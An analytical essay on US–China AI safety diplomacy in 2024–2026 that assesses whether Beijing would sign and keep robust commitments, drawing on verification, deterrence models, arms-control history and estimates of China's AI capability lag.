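# Would China keep AI safety commitments? Incentives, verification and enforcement

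## What China and the United States have agreed on AI safety

China and the United States are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024 their governments have talked, on and off, about the risks that criminals or terrorists might misuse AI, that an accident might set off a military crisis, or that people might lose control of the systems they build. Efforts to prevent such harms are usually called AI safety. The talks have so far produced a few statements of principle, a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue with a second session planned for late November 2026, but no treaty. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected in May 2026 that Beijing would not honour one. Assessing that objection requires distinguishing between kinds of agreement, because officials and journalists use the word for anything from a shared sentiment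 to a binding limit.

### Terms

A commitment is a government's public undertaking to do or not do something, whether legally binding or only political. A commitment is robust if it changes what the state would otherwise do, it is precise enough that a state could break it, other parties can check it, and breaking it would leave the state worse off. Compliance is acting as the commitment says, whatever the motive. Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is complying, mainly by detecting breaches. Enforcement is what other parties do after a breach to penalize the state or end the breach.

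A bar owner who promises the neighbours to be considerate about noise has made a commitment, but no particular evening could prove that the owner had broken it. Suppose the owner, who normally plays music until midnight, instead promises to switch it off at ten and leaves a deposit with the residents' association, which keeps part of the money each time the music runs late. This second promise is robust. The owner complies on any night when the music stops by ten, even if it stops only because the amplifier has failed. The neighbours verify by listening, and the association enforces by keeping the money. AI commitments are harder to verify, because outsiders can observe very little of what happens inside a data centre or a military command post, while anyone next door to a bar can hear its music.

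A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. US export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. In November 2026, the best chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence from the American designer Nvidia was the H200, a second-tier product, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. American officials and AI companies accuse Chinese firms of systematically distilling US models, and Beijing calls the accusation groundless, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*.

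### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this wording from the White House's account of their meeting. China had already warned, in a 2021 paper on military AI that Lonergan also cites, that such systems could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

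Official talks then stopped for about two years, until President Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The two sides may have wanted to discuss different things. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spoke of keeping powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had called before the summit for a "race to the top" on safety, a much wider subject. Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but Beijing did not confirm this timetable.

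### The incident channel and the "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

About four months later, on 20 September 2026, Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. According to The Business Times, Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that export controls had not been on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the New York round as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The officials who negotiate tariffs are therefore also responsible for the AI dialogue.

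Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. The White House published the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It listed a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange to take place by November, and a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". Researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Trump prefers it as a name for AI in general, so the dialogue's title does not show that its agenda is about those hypothetical systems.

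The Chinese accounts match the American one on the two new arrangements but differ on other points. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to adopt the term "super intelligence". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence" throughout. The Chinese government's readout of the leaders' meeting included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control" and a joint aim of preventing misuse and abuse of AI. Lonergan quotes both points from the Chinese text, but only the dialogue and the channel from the American text.

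American officials stressed how little they had conceded. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

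### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Pre-release testing is closer to AI safety researchers' work than any other subject either government has named. But exchanging testing practices would not commit either country to test models or to hold back those that fail.

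Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The closest statement in the Chinese account is more general. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

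The two versions are compatible. Xi may have agreed to the military rule in the meeting and left it out of the published account, or Bessent may have made a general sentiment sound firmer on television. The public record does not show which happened. The leaders were able to agree on written wording about nuclear war that same day. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (Anews, 2026) reports that Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

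Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump went further than Bessent had, announcing that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a change of tone from September. He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue begins") that the dialogue's second session would be held on 27 November. It also described several rounds of preparatory contact over the agenda and participants. In a Caixin commentary of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would take the talks from exchanging practices to setting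 duties. It remains unconfirmed whether the second session went ahead and what came of it.

### How robust the commitments are

The table shows whether each item meets the four conditions for a robust commitment. The entries are judgements based on the public wording, and a confidential text could change them.

| Undertaking | Changes conduct? | Precise enough to break? | Can the other side check it? | Costly to break? |
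|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (November 2024) | Probably not | Partly | No agreed means | No stated cost |
| AI dialogue (May and September 2026) | Only by bringing officials together | Yes, as to the date | Yes | Slightly |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Yes, if a government reports its own failures | No | Barely | No stated cost |
| Exchange of testing practices (Bessent, 10 November 2026) | Perhaps | No | Only what the other side chooses to share | No stated cost |
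| Human involvement in military decisions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Perhaps | No | No agreed means | No stated cost |
| "Joint guardrails" (Trump, 20 November 2026) | Unknown | No published text | Unknown | Unknown |

The nuclear statement looks most like a rule, because a government that let a machine order a launch would plainly have broken it. But neither government has much reason to hand over that decision, so the promise probably required them to give up nothing. The statement also does not cover earlier steps, such as identifying an incoming missile or ranking a commander's options, where software can influence the choice a human makes. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications systems unrealistic. He proposes building on the 2024 consensus with red lines that both sides can accept and more detailed rules for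 assessing and controlling the risks, according to AI Safety China.

The incident channel would change conduct if it carried a real duty to report, because governments do not normally tell rivals about their own dangerous accidents. No such duty is visible. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not define an incident and that it is unclear what notice each side would owe the other. Without a definition, silence on the line could mean that nothing has happened, that an incident fell below an unstated threshold, or that one side is hiding something. If an incident later came to light by other means, the government that had kept quiet would be embarrassed, but it could answer that it had never promised to report that kind of event.

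The Shenzhen understanding would matter most if it were real and specific. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to speed up their decisions and act faster than their adversaries. Requiring a human to approve each step would slow those decisions, so a strict rule would deprive the Chinese military, and presumably the American military, of speed it wants. But in a single interview Bessent described the rule both as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks and attacks its own target during an operation that a general has approved would violate the first version but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has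 explained what counts as major, how much human participation would suffice or how anyone would monitor compliance.

China and the United States have also promised to meet again for dialogue by the end of November. This is their only commitment that an outsider could easily catch either government breaking.

Erica Lonergan reached a similar conclusion about the September arrangements in the magazine War on the Rocks, two weeks before Shenzhen. She judged that they are not arms control because they would not restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. What Bessent described after Shenzhen gives no reason to classify the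 talks differently.

Such measures can still be useful. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warned before the Beijing summit that one country could misread another's malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. A working phone line helps reduce that danger even if neither side gives up any capability, because both want to avoid an accidental war. The line requires much less trust than a limit on frontier models would, since a government loses little by using it honestly. For the same reason, honest use of the line would be weak evidence of how either government would behave under a limit that required a significant sacrifice.

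The United States has been vague too. It proposed the notification mechanism but published no definition of an incident, and a senior American official ruled out anything resembling global governance. The exchanges so far have not seriously tested either country's reliability.

It is therefore unclear whether Beijing would sign a robust commitment, and whether it would keep one it had signed. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. A government that expects nobody to check can sign and then cheat, while a government may refuse to sign because it takes its signature seriously. A refusal could mean that Beijing planned to break the commitment, or that it could not live with the terms.

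## The argument that China would not keep an AI safety agreement

Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government was very unlikely to accept real limits on its AI and would probably not respect them if it did. During the first Trump administration, he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. Under Biden, he led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council, where he also worked on the chip export controls that he now wants to tighten.

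The article gives his own opinion. The Council on Foreign Relations takes no institutional positions, and his colleague Sebastian Mallaby disagrees with him. According to The Wire China, Mallaby thinks that the chip controls have failed and that the United States and China should strike a safety agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.

### The premises and the conclusions

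McGuire does not number his claims, but they fit together as five premises and two conclusions.

1. Beijing's main aim in AI is to close the capability gap with the United States, which he put at eight months. It worries less about terrorists or criminals misusing a model.
2. Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. In Geneva in 2024, he writes, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls.
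3. Beijing distrusts arms control and would see any limit on its AI as a form of it. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also has a poor record of keeping the arms control commitments it does make.
4. Nobody could verify an agreement.
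5. Beijing does not fear American reprisal for a breach.
6. Therefore Beijing is extremely unlikely to sign an agreement that would meaningfully hinder its effort to catch up.
7. Therefore, if it did sign one, it would probably not comply.

He infers that an effective agreement is out of reach as long as Beijing believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal. He thinks Washington can change these conditions.

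### What each premise supports

The table splits the premise about arms control in two because distrust of agreements would give China a reason not to sign them, whereas a poor record of keeping them would give others a reason to expect breaches.

| Premise | Supports "would not sign"? | Supports "would not keep"? | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing puts catching up first | Yes | Yes, as the motive for cheating | Both conclusions lose their main support |
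| Beijing uses talks to get technology | Weakly | No | Very little |
| Beijing distrusts arms control | Yes | Slightly | Refusal is less certain, but the wish to catch up could still explain it |
| China has a poor record of compliance | No | Yes | A breach is less likely, but the motive and the opportunity remain |
| Nobody could verify an agreement | No | Yes | Beijing could still cheat if it expected no reprisal |
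| Beijing does not fear reprisal | No | Yes | Beijing could still cheat if it expected nobody to notice |

China's wish to catch up is the strongest part of this argument, but it is mainly a reason to refuse limits on developing stronger models. It gives Beijing less reason to refuse a rule against releasing models that could help someone make a biological weapon. McGuire himself accepts that both countries have an interest in preventing such releases. The rule would still put some burden on Chinese firms. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that almost all Chinese models are open source, meaning anyone can download and alter them, and that China relies on this openness to spread its technology.

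The argument doesn't depend much on the claim that Beijing uses talks to get technology. A government determined to catch up would resist slowing down whether or not it hoped to get chips from the talks. If the claim is right, it weakens the case that Beijing would not sign, because a government that wants something from a negotiation may accept a limit in exchange.

McGuire also needs only one of his claims about verification and reprisal to be true. Suppose Beijing would gain 10 units from cheating on a limit and lose 50 from the penalty. It would expect to lose overall if it thought there was more than a one-in-five chance that Washington would catch it and impose the penalty, because a fifth of 50 is 10. No penalty can deter cheating if there is no chance of detection, and detection without a penalty deters only through embarrassment.

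His reasons for expecting China to cheat partly conflict with his reasons for expecting it to refuse to sign. A government that could cheat safely would lose almost nothing by signing and might gain some American restraint. Beijing's reluctance to accept arms control therefore suggests that it expects signing to constrain it at least a little.

McGuire could reply that he raises cheating only in case China signs, which he thinks is unlikely. But if China did sign, it would have come to believe either that the limit served its interests, which would make compliance more likely than he supposes, or that it could cheat safely. China's attitude in May 2026 is poor evidence of which it would believe.

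### The three options

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's position:

- Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its promises and does not use its stronger AI against the United States.
- Washington could apply "maximum pressure": close the loopholes in the export controls and widen the American lead, while holding safety talks that leave the controls off the agenda.
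- Washington could keep its present policy and wait for an AI disaster, or a near miss, to frighten Chinese leaders into cooperating.

He chooses maximum pressure because he thinks the United States would risk its security if it loosened the controls and trusted Chinese goodwill, or if it waited for a disaster bad enough to change Beijing's mind.

McGuire's case for pressure starts with China's shortage of computing power. He expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, which leaves Chinese developers dependent on American chips that they buy, smuggle or use remotely. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a podcast with his Council colleague Mallaby, he said that a Chinese company could legally train a model entirely on an American cloud service. McGuire argues that if Washington closed these routes, it could extend its lead from eight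 months to eighteen or twenty-four. He thinks Beijing would then see American AI as a profound threat to its security and would probably want negotiations to limit the United States, even modestly.

McGuire also wants a long lead for the sake of regulation. He told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that good AI regulation takes time and that mistakes in it slow a country down, so a country far ahead can take more care. That benefit does not depend on China signing anything. A reader could support maximum pressure while doubting that it would produce an agreement, or accept McGuire's account of Beijing but reject maximum pressure as the response.

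Washington has not tried the remedy. A House committee found that the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to the headline of a Reuters report of 19 November 2026 listed among McGuire's media appearances on the Council on Foreign Relations website.

The three options also leave out some approaches. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to encourage a mutual deal. McGuire wants to widen the US lead before negotiating, whereas Salib and Goldstein think China would not agree to a deal that made that lead permanent.

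MacCarthy and Schonander object that McGuire treats the talks as an arms control negotiation. They think the two governments should instead share testing methods and take precautions in parallel, each for its own reasons. McGuire's argument does not count against this proposal, because neither side would be relying on the other to keep a promise. But parallel action can't get a government to observe a limit it would rather ignore, and McGuire is asking about commitments of that kind.

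### Detecting breaches of an agreement that nobody can verify

McGuire writes that any agreement "would be impossible to verify". He also predicts that under maximum pressure Beijing would be far more likely to comply, because it would "fear detection and reprisal" by a United States with superior AI. However, Beijing would have no reason to fear detection if nobody could detect a breach.

The best way to reconcile the two statements is to read one as a description of 2026 and the other as a forecast. With models eighteen months or more ahead of China's, American intelligence agencies might become much better at breaking into Chinese networks, sifting intercepted messages and noticing unusual activity at data centres. McGuire told Mallaby that whoever has the better AI will have the advantage in cyber operations. Detection also does not have to be certain to deter cheating, and in the example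 above a one-in-four chance would be enough.

This reading assumes that better AI helps those searching more than those hiding. China could run a forbidden project on computers with no outside connection, and its own models, though weaker, could help it find and close the gaps that American spies use. The reading also assumes that a breach would look different from permitted work. An illegal training run may use the same chips and electricity as a legal one, so an agency might know that a data centre was busy but not whether the work broke the rules.

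Beijing would also have to believe that Washington could see what China was doing. Washington could prove this by revealing something it had found, but that would show China which systems to secure. Because its AI would be weaker, China would have no equivalent way to check whether the United States was respecting its own limits, however modest. McGuire therefore assumes that fear of American power would lead Beijing to accept an agreement in which it had to trust Washington.

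If the reconciliation works, "impossible" is too strong, because detection improves with better tools. Inspectors or monitoring devices might also raise the odds of detection, perhaps without an eighteen-month lead. If some breaches leave no evidence that any tool could find, a longer lead would not help detect them. Maximum pressure might then get China to sign a limit that it could still break in secret.

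### The Cuban Missile Crisis

McGuire attributes part of China's distrust of arms control to its history. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. McGuire writes that the two countries' nuclear negotiations had achieved nothing substantive before then, and that Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare.

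The events of 1963 fit his account. In June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August, together with Britain, they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Washington and London had proposed a ban on the same kinds of test in August 1962, two months before the crisis, but Moscow had rejected it. The crisis was probably one reason Moscow changed its position, although public alarm about radioactive fallout and Moscow's worsening quarrel with Beijing also favoured a treaty.

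McGuire's claim about the years before 1962 is too sweeping. From early November 1958 until September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out no nuclear test explosions. This moratorium changed all three countries' behavior, and it was clear what would end it. But it rested on separate declarations made around the opening of test-ban talks in Geneva, not on a treaty. President Dwight Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. McGuire could fairly cite the episode as a warning about informal promises, but the moratorium was still a substantive result.

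In the Antarctic Treaty of December 1959, twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to ban military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. The treaty is binding, and it allows the original signatories to inspect one another's stations at any time. The two rivals gave up little, since neither kept weapons there. The treaty also did not come out of US–Soviet nuclear negotiations, so it does not strictly contradict McGuire. But it does show that enemies could agree on a precise ban with intrusive inspection before the Cuban missile crisis frightened them.

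The crisis did not lead at once to severe limits either. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and each conducted more tests after it than before. They first agreed to limit the number of their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had largely caught up. China may be following the same path. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* says China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating from behind, and considers this the stronger parallel to AI. That would be a bad sign for a strategy that depends on China negotiating from much further behind.

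China also had a nuclear scare in 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border and Soviet officials hinted at a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. Senior Chinese leaders left Beijing that October for fear of an attack. China responded by improving relations with Washington, not by taking up arms control. A frightening AI incident might therefore not have the effect that McGuire expects from the precedent of the Cuban missile crisis. His main argument does not depend on the analogy, because Beijing may distrust arms control whatever the reason.

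### Sacks's shorter version

Doubts about China's reliability are common in Washington. After the Beijing summit, Semafor reported that even some supporters of AI talks were wary of trusting China, and that the debate did not divide neatly by party. In September 2026, David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said on Fox News, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted AI with the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry and said that China had "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced systems.

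Sacks was responding to a different proposal from the one McGuire had considered in May. The heads of leading American AI companies had just called for slower development, and Sacks thought that slowing down would let China win. He also saw less need for an agreement than McGuire, who thinks that dealing with catastrophic misuse will eventually require cooperation. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that worry about AI was "becoming a panic".

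His sentence plays on "trust, but verify", the Russian proverb that President Ronald Reagan liked to quote in arms talks with Moscow. It leaves out McGuire's claims about China's motives, record and lack of fear, so the prediction that China would cheat depends almost entirely on verification. Distrust alone adds little to the argument, since it is the reason governments ask for verification. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact that would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust.

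The contrast with the Soviet Union is also less sharp than Sacks implied. American and Soviet negotiators could not verify everything either, so in 1963 they banned the tests they could detect from a distance and left out the ones they could not agree how to inspect. An AI agreement could do the same if outsiders can see evidence of whether some useful limits on AI are being kept.

In May Sacks had been more hopeful. He told Fox Business, in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, that talks were worthwhile even if they achieved only a little, and he cited the 2024 statement on AI and nuclear weapons as an earlier success. That statement also has no agreed means of verification, but the two countries give up little by keeping it, whereas a slowdown would give each a strong reason to cheat.

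## Why a country that is behind might refuse limits or accept them

A mutual freeze on developing stronger AI models would hurt a country that is behind more than one that is ahead. If China and the United States stopped, both would give up whatever the next models could do for medicine, industry or war, but China would also lose its chance to catch up.

A country that is behind may still want limits, because if it keeps falling behind, the leader may gain military or economic advantages that it cannot match. A limit on the leader would prevent that. How attractive a limit is to each country depends heavily on its form. Suppose the best American models score 100 on a capability scale and the best Chinese models score 80. A freeze would hold them at those scores. A ceiling of 100 for both countries would stop American developers immediately but let Chinese developers continue until they caught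 up. China should much prefer the ceiling, and the United States the freeze.

Countries that are behind sometimes accept unequal limits. In 1922 Japan signed a treaty that limited its battleship tonnage to three-fifths of America's or Britain's. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought Japan would fall even further behind in an unrestricted building race against a much richer country. Japan also got the United States and Britain to promise not to strengthen several of their Pacific bases. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

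### A condition for signing

In a simple model, the follower signs a mutual freeze if

s > q × W

where s is the value it puts on reducing the risks that both countries share, q is its chance of catching up if the race goes on, and W is the value of catching up. By signing, it gives up q × W on average. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the condition.

| Situation | s | q | W | q × W | Follower's decision |
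|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present gap | 4 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | Refuses |
| Wider gap, catching up worth the same | 4 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | Signs |
| Wider gap, catching up worth more | 4 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Refuses |

A wider gap could raise W because the follower would have a larger disadvantage to remove. Catching up with a country that is slightly ahead removes a slight disadvantage, but catching up would be worth far more if the leader's AI could disable the follower's air defences.

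McGuire predicts that a much longer American lead would lead Beijing to negotiate. In this model, that requires q to fall faster than W rises, and even this may not be enough. Between the first and last rows of the table, q falls to a third while W rises two and a half times. Their product drops from 6 to 5, but the follower still refuses because 5 is more than 4.

McGuire could reply that the model leaves out his main mechanism. He expects Beijing to want limits on American AI because it would fear American AI, but s covers only the risks both countries share. If b is the value to the follower of restraining the leader, the follower signs when s + b > q × W. The fear that raises W to 50 would also raise b, and in the last row any b above 1 would change the decision.

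A country that fears the leading country therefore has a reason to race and a reason to negotiate. Which reason is stronger depends on how much of the danger an agreement would remove. McGuire speaks of "modest constraints" on American AI, which might not remove much. Beijing would value tighter constraints more, but Washington would be less willing to offer them.

The model also treats the freeze as permanent and assumes that both sides would keep it. China would give up less by accepting a one-year pause, because it could go back to trying to catch up afterwards. Whether China would keep a limit it had signed depends on other factors, mainly the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. China's decision also depends on its leaders' own estimate of q. They might still think China could catch up long after American analysts had concluded that it couldn't, perhaps because they expected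 tighter export controls to speed up the growth of China's own chip industry.

### What the leader has reason to offer

A mutual limit would reduce the risks both countries share and give the United States some protection against China catching up. The further ahead the United States is, the less valuable that protection is.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States values the reduction in shared risk at 3, would lose 20 if China caught up, and would give up 6 by halting its own progress. If China's chance of catching up, q, is 0.3, the limit is worth 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 to the United States, which is more than 6, so it signs. If q is only 0.1, the limit is worth 5 and the United States refuses. China, with s at 4 and W at 20, would refuse in the first case and sign in the second. Both would sign only if q were between 0.15 and 0.2.

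Maximum pressure could therefore make China willing to sign just when the United States no longer wanted to. Fear of the technology itself would make an agreement easier. If the United States valued the reduction in shared risk at 5 instead of 3, it would sign whenever q was above 0.05. With a long lead, the United States would also give up less by being cautious, as McGuire has argued about regulation. But it could then slow down on its own and speed up again when it liked, so it would have little need to bind itself in a treaty with China.

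Trump showed little interest in limits in September 2026. On the 13th he played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. The next day he called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. A leader who feared losing first place would have some reason to want a mutual limit, so Trump's remark makes more sense if he assumed that only the United States would slow down.

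### How far behind China is

Several organisations that test AI models have published estimates close to McGuire's eight months, but not all of the estimates measure how far China is behind the United States. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared Chinese and American models directly. So did Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index.

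Epoch has also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same comparison for hacking and related tasks.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, May 2026 | China and the United States in AI generally | 8 months |
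| CAISI, May 2026 | The best publicly released Chinese and American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, models to December 2025 | Chinese models and the American frontier | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models from any country | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |

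The gap between open and closed models could shrink without China getting any closer, for example if an American company released a very strong open-weight model. The comparison would also miss a strong Chinese model that its developer kept closed. AISI's figure is more informative about China than its title suggests, because both open models AISI tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese, but it covers only cyber tasks.

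CAISI's study is the best support for McGuire's number. The agency used the pattern of right and wrong answers on test problems to estimate each model's ability and each problem's difficulty. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models that were only about two months old.

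CAISI had reasons to trust its own tests more, because it chose them before it saw the results and some were unpublished, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. On one unpublished software test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On unpublished competition mathematics, the two scored nearly the same. Over all the tests, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given problem, so its odds were about twelve times as high. CAISI compared only released models, and laboratories in either country may have had better unreleased ones.

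In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and estimates of China's lag behind the United States in AI began to vary more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

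K3 did much worse than the leading models on other tests. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39 percent of the problems in a very hard mathematics test, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. In a separate test involving 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

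The institutes did not convert these results into months, but the blogger thezvi did in *On Kimi K3*, estimating that the model is at least four months behind and probably six. He added that "the months are denser now", because AI is improving faster. McGuire writes that models double in capability every four months. He does not say how he measures capability, but if he is right, an eight-month lead is two doublings, or a factor of four. The twenty-four-month lead he hopes tighter controls could produce would be six doublings, or a factor of sixty-four. A lag can therefore get shorter in months while the gap in capability grows.

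It is less clear what all this implies about q. Epoch's figures show Chinese developers staying within reach of the frontier for three years without taking the lead, and keeping up in this way may not make them any more likely to win. Still, Beijing could easily look at that record, and at K3, and conclude that it has a good chance. The evidence supports McGuire's comment after the September summit, reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

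### China's share of computing power

McGuire's other important figure, which puts China's AI computing power at 2 percent of that of American firms, covers only production. If a Chinese company rents American chips in a Malaysian data centre, China uses more computing power but the 2 percent doesn't change. CAISI, Epoch and AISI measured model performance, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the figure.

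They do raise the question of how a country that makes so little computing power stays within eight months of the frontier. If the answer is mainly access to American chips, as McGuire thinks, closing the loopholes could reduce q a great deal. If Chinese developers instead get more out of each chip, closing the loopholes would reduce q by less. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. This is weak evidence of efficiency, because CAISI used the prices developers charge, and a company can sell below cost to win customers.

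### Beijing's response to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. In the same essay, he warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep China behind by ending sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to it and cracking down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

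Chinese state media and officials focused on those measures. The state-run Global Times said in an editorial the next day that the essay was "packed with containment provisions" and amounted to a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together.

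Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Guo had responded to Amodei's framing and had taken no position on any particular mechanism for slowing down. When a safety proposal also aims to preserve American leadership, Zhao expects Beijing to weigh its effects on competition as well as its safety benefits. Sacks's claim that China had "already rejected" slowing the most advanced systems goes further than the ministry's reply.

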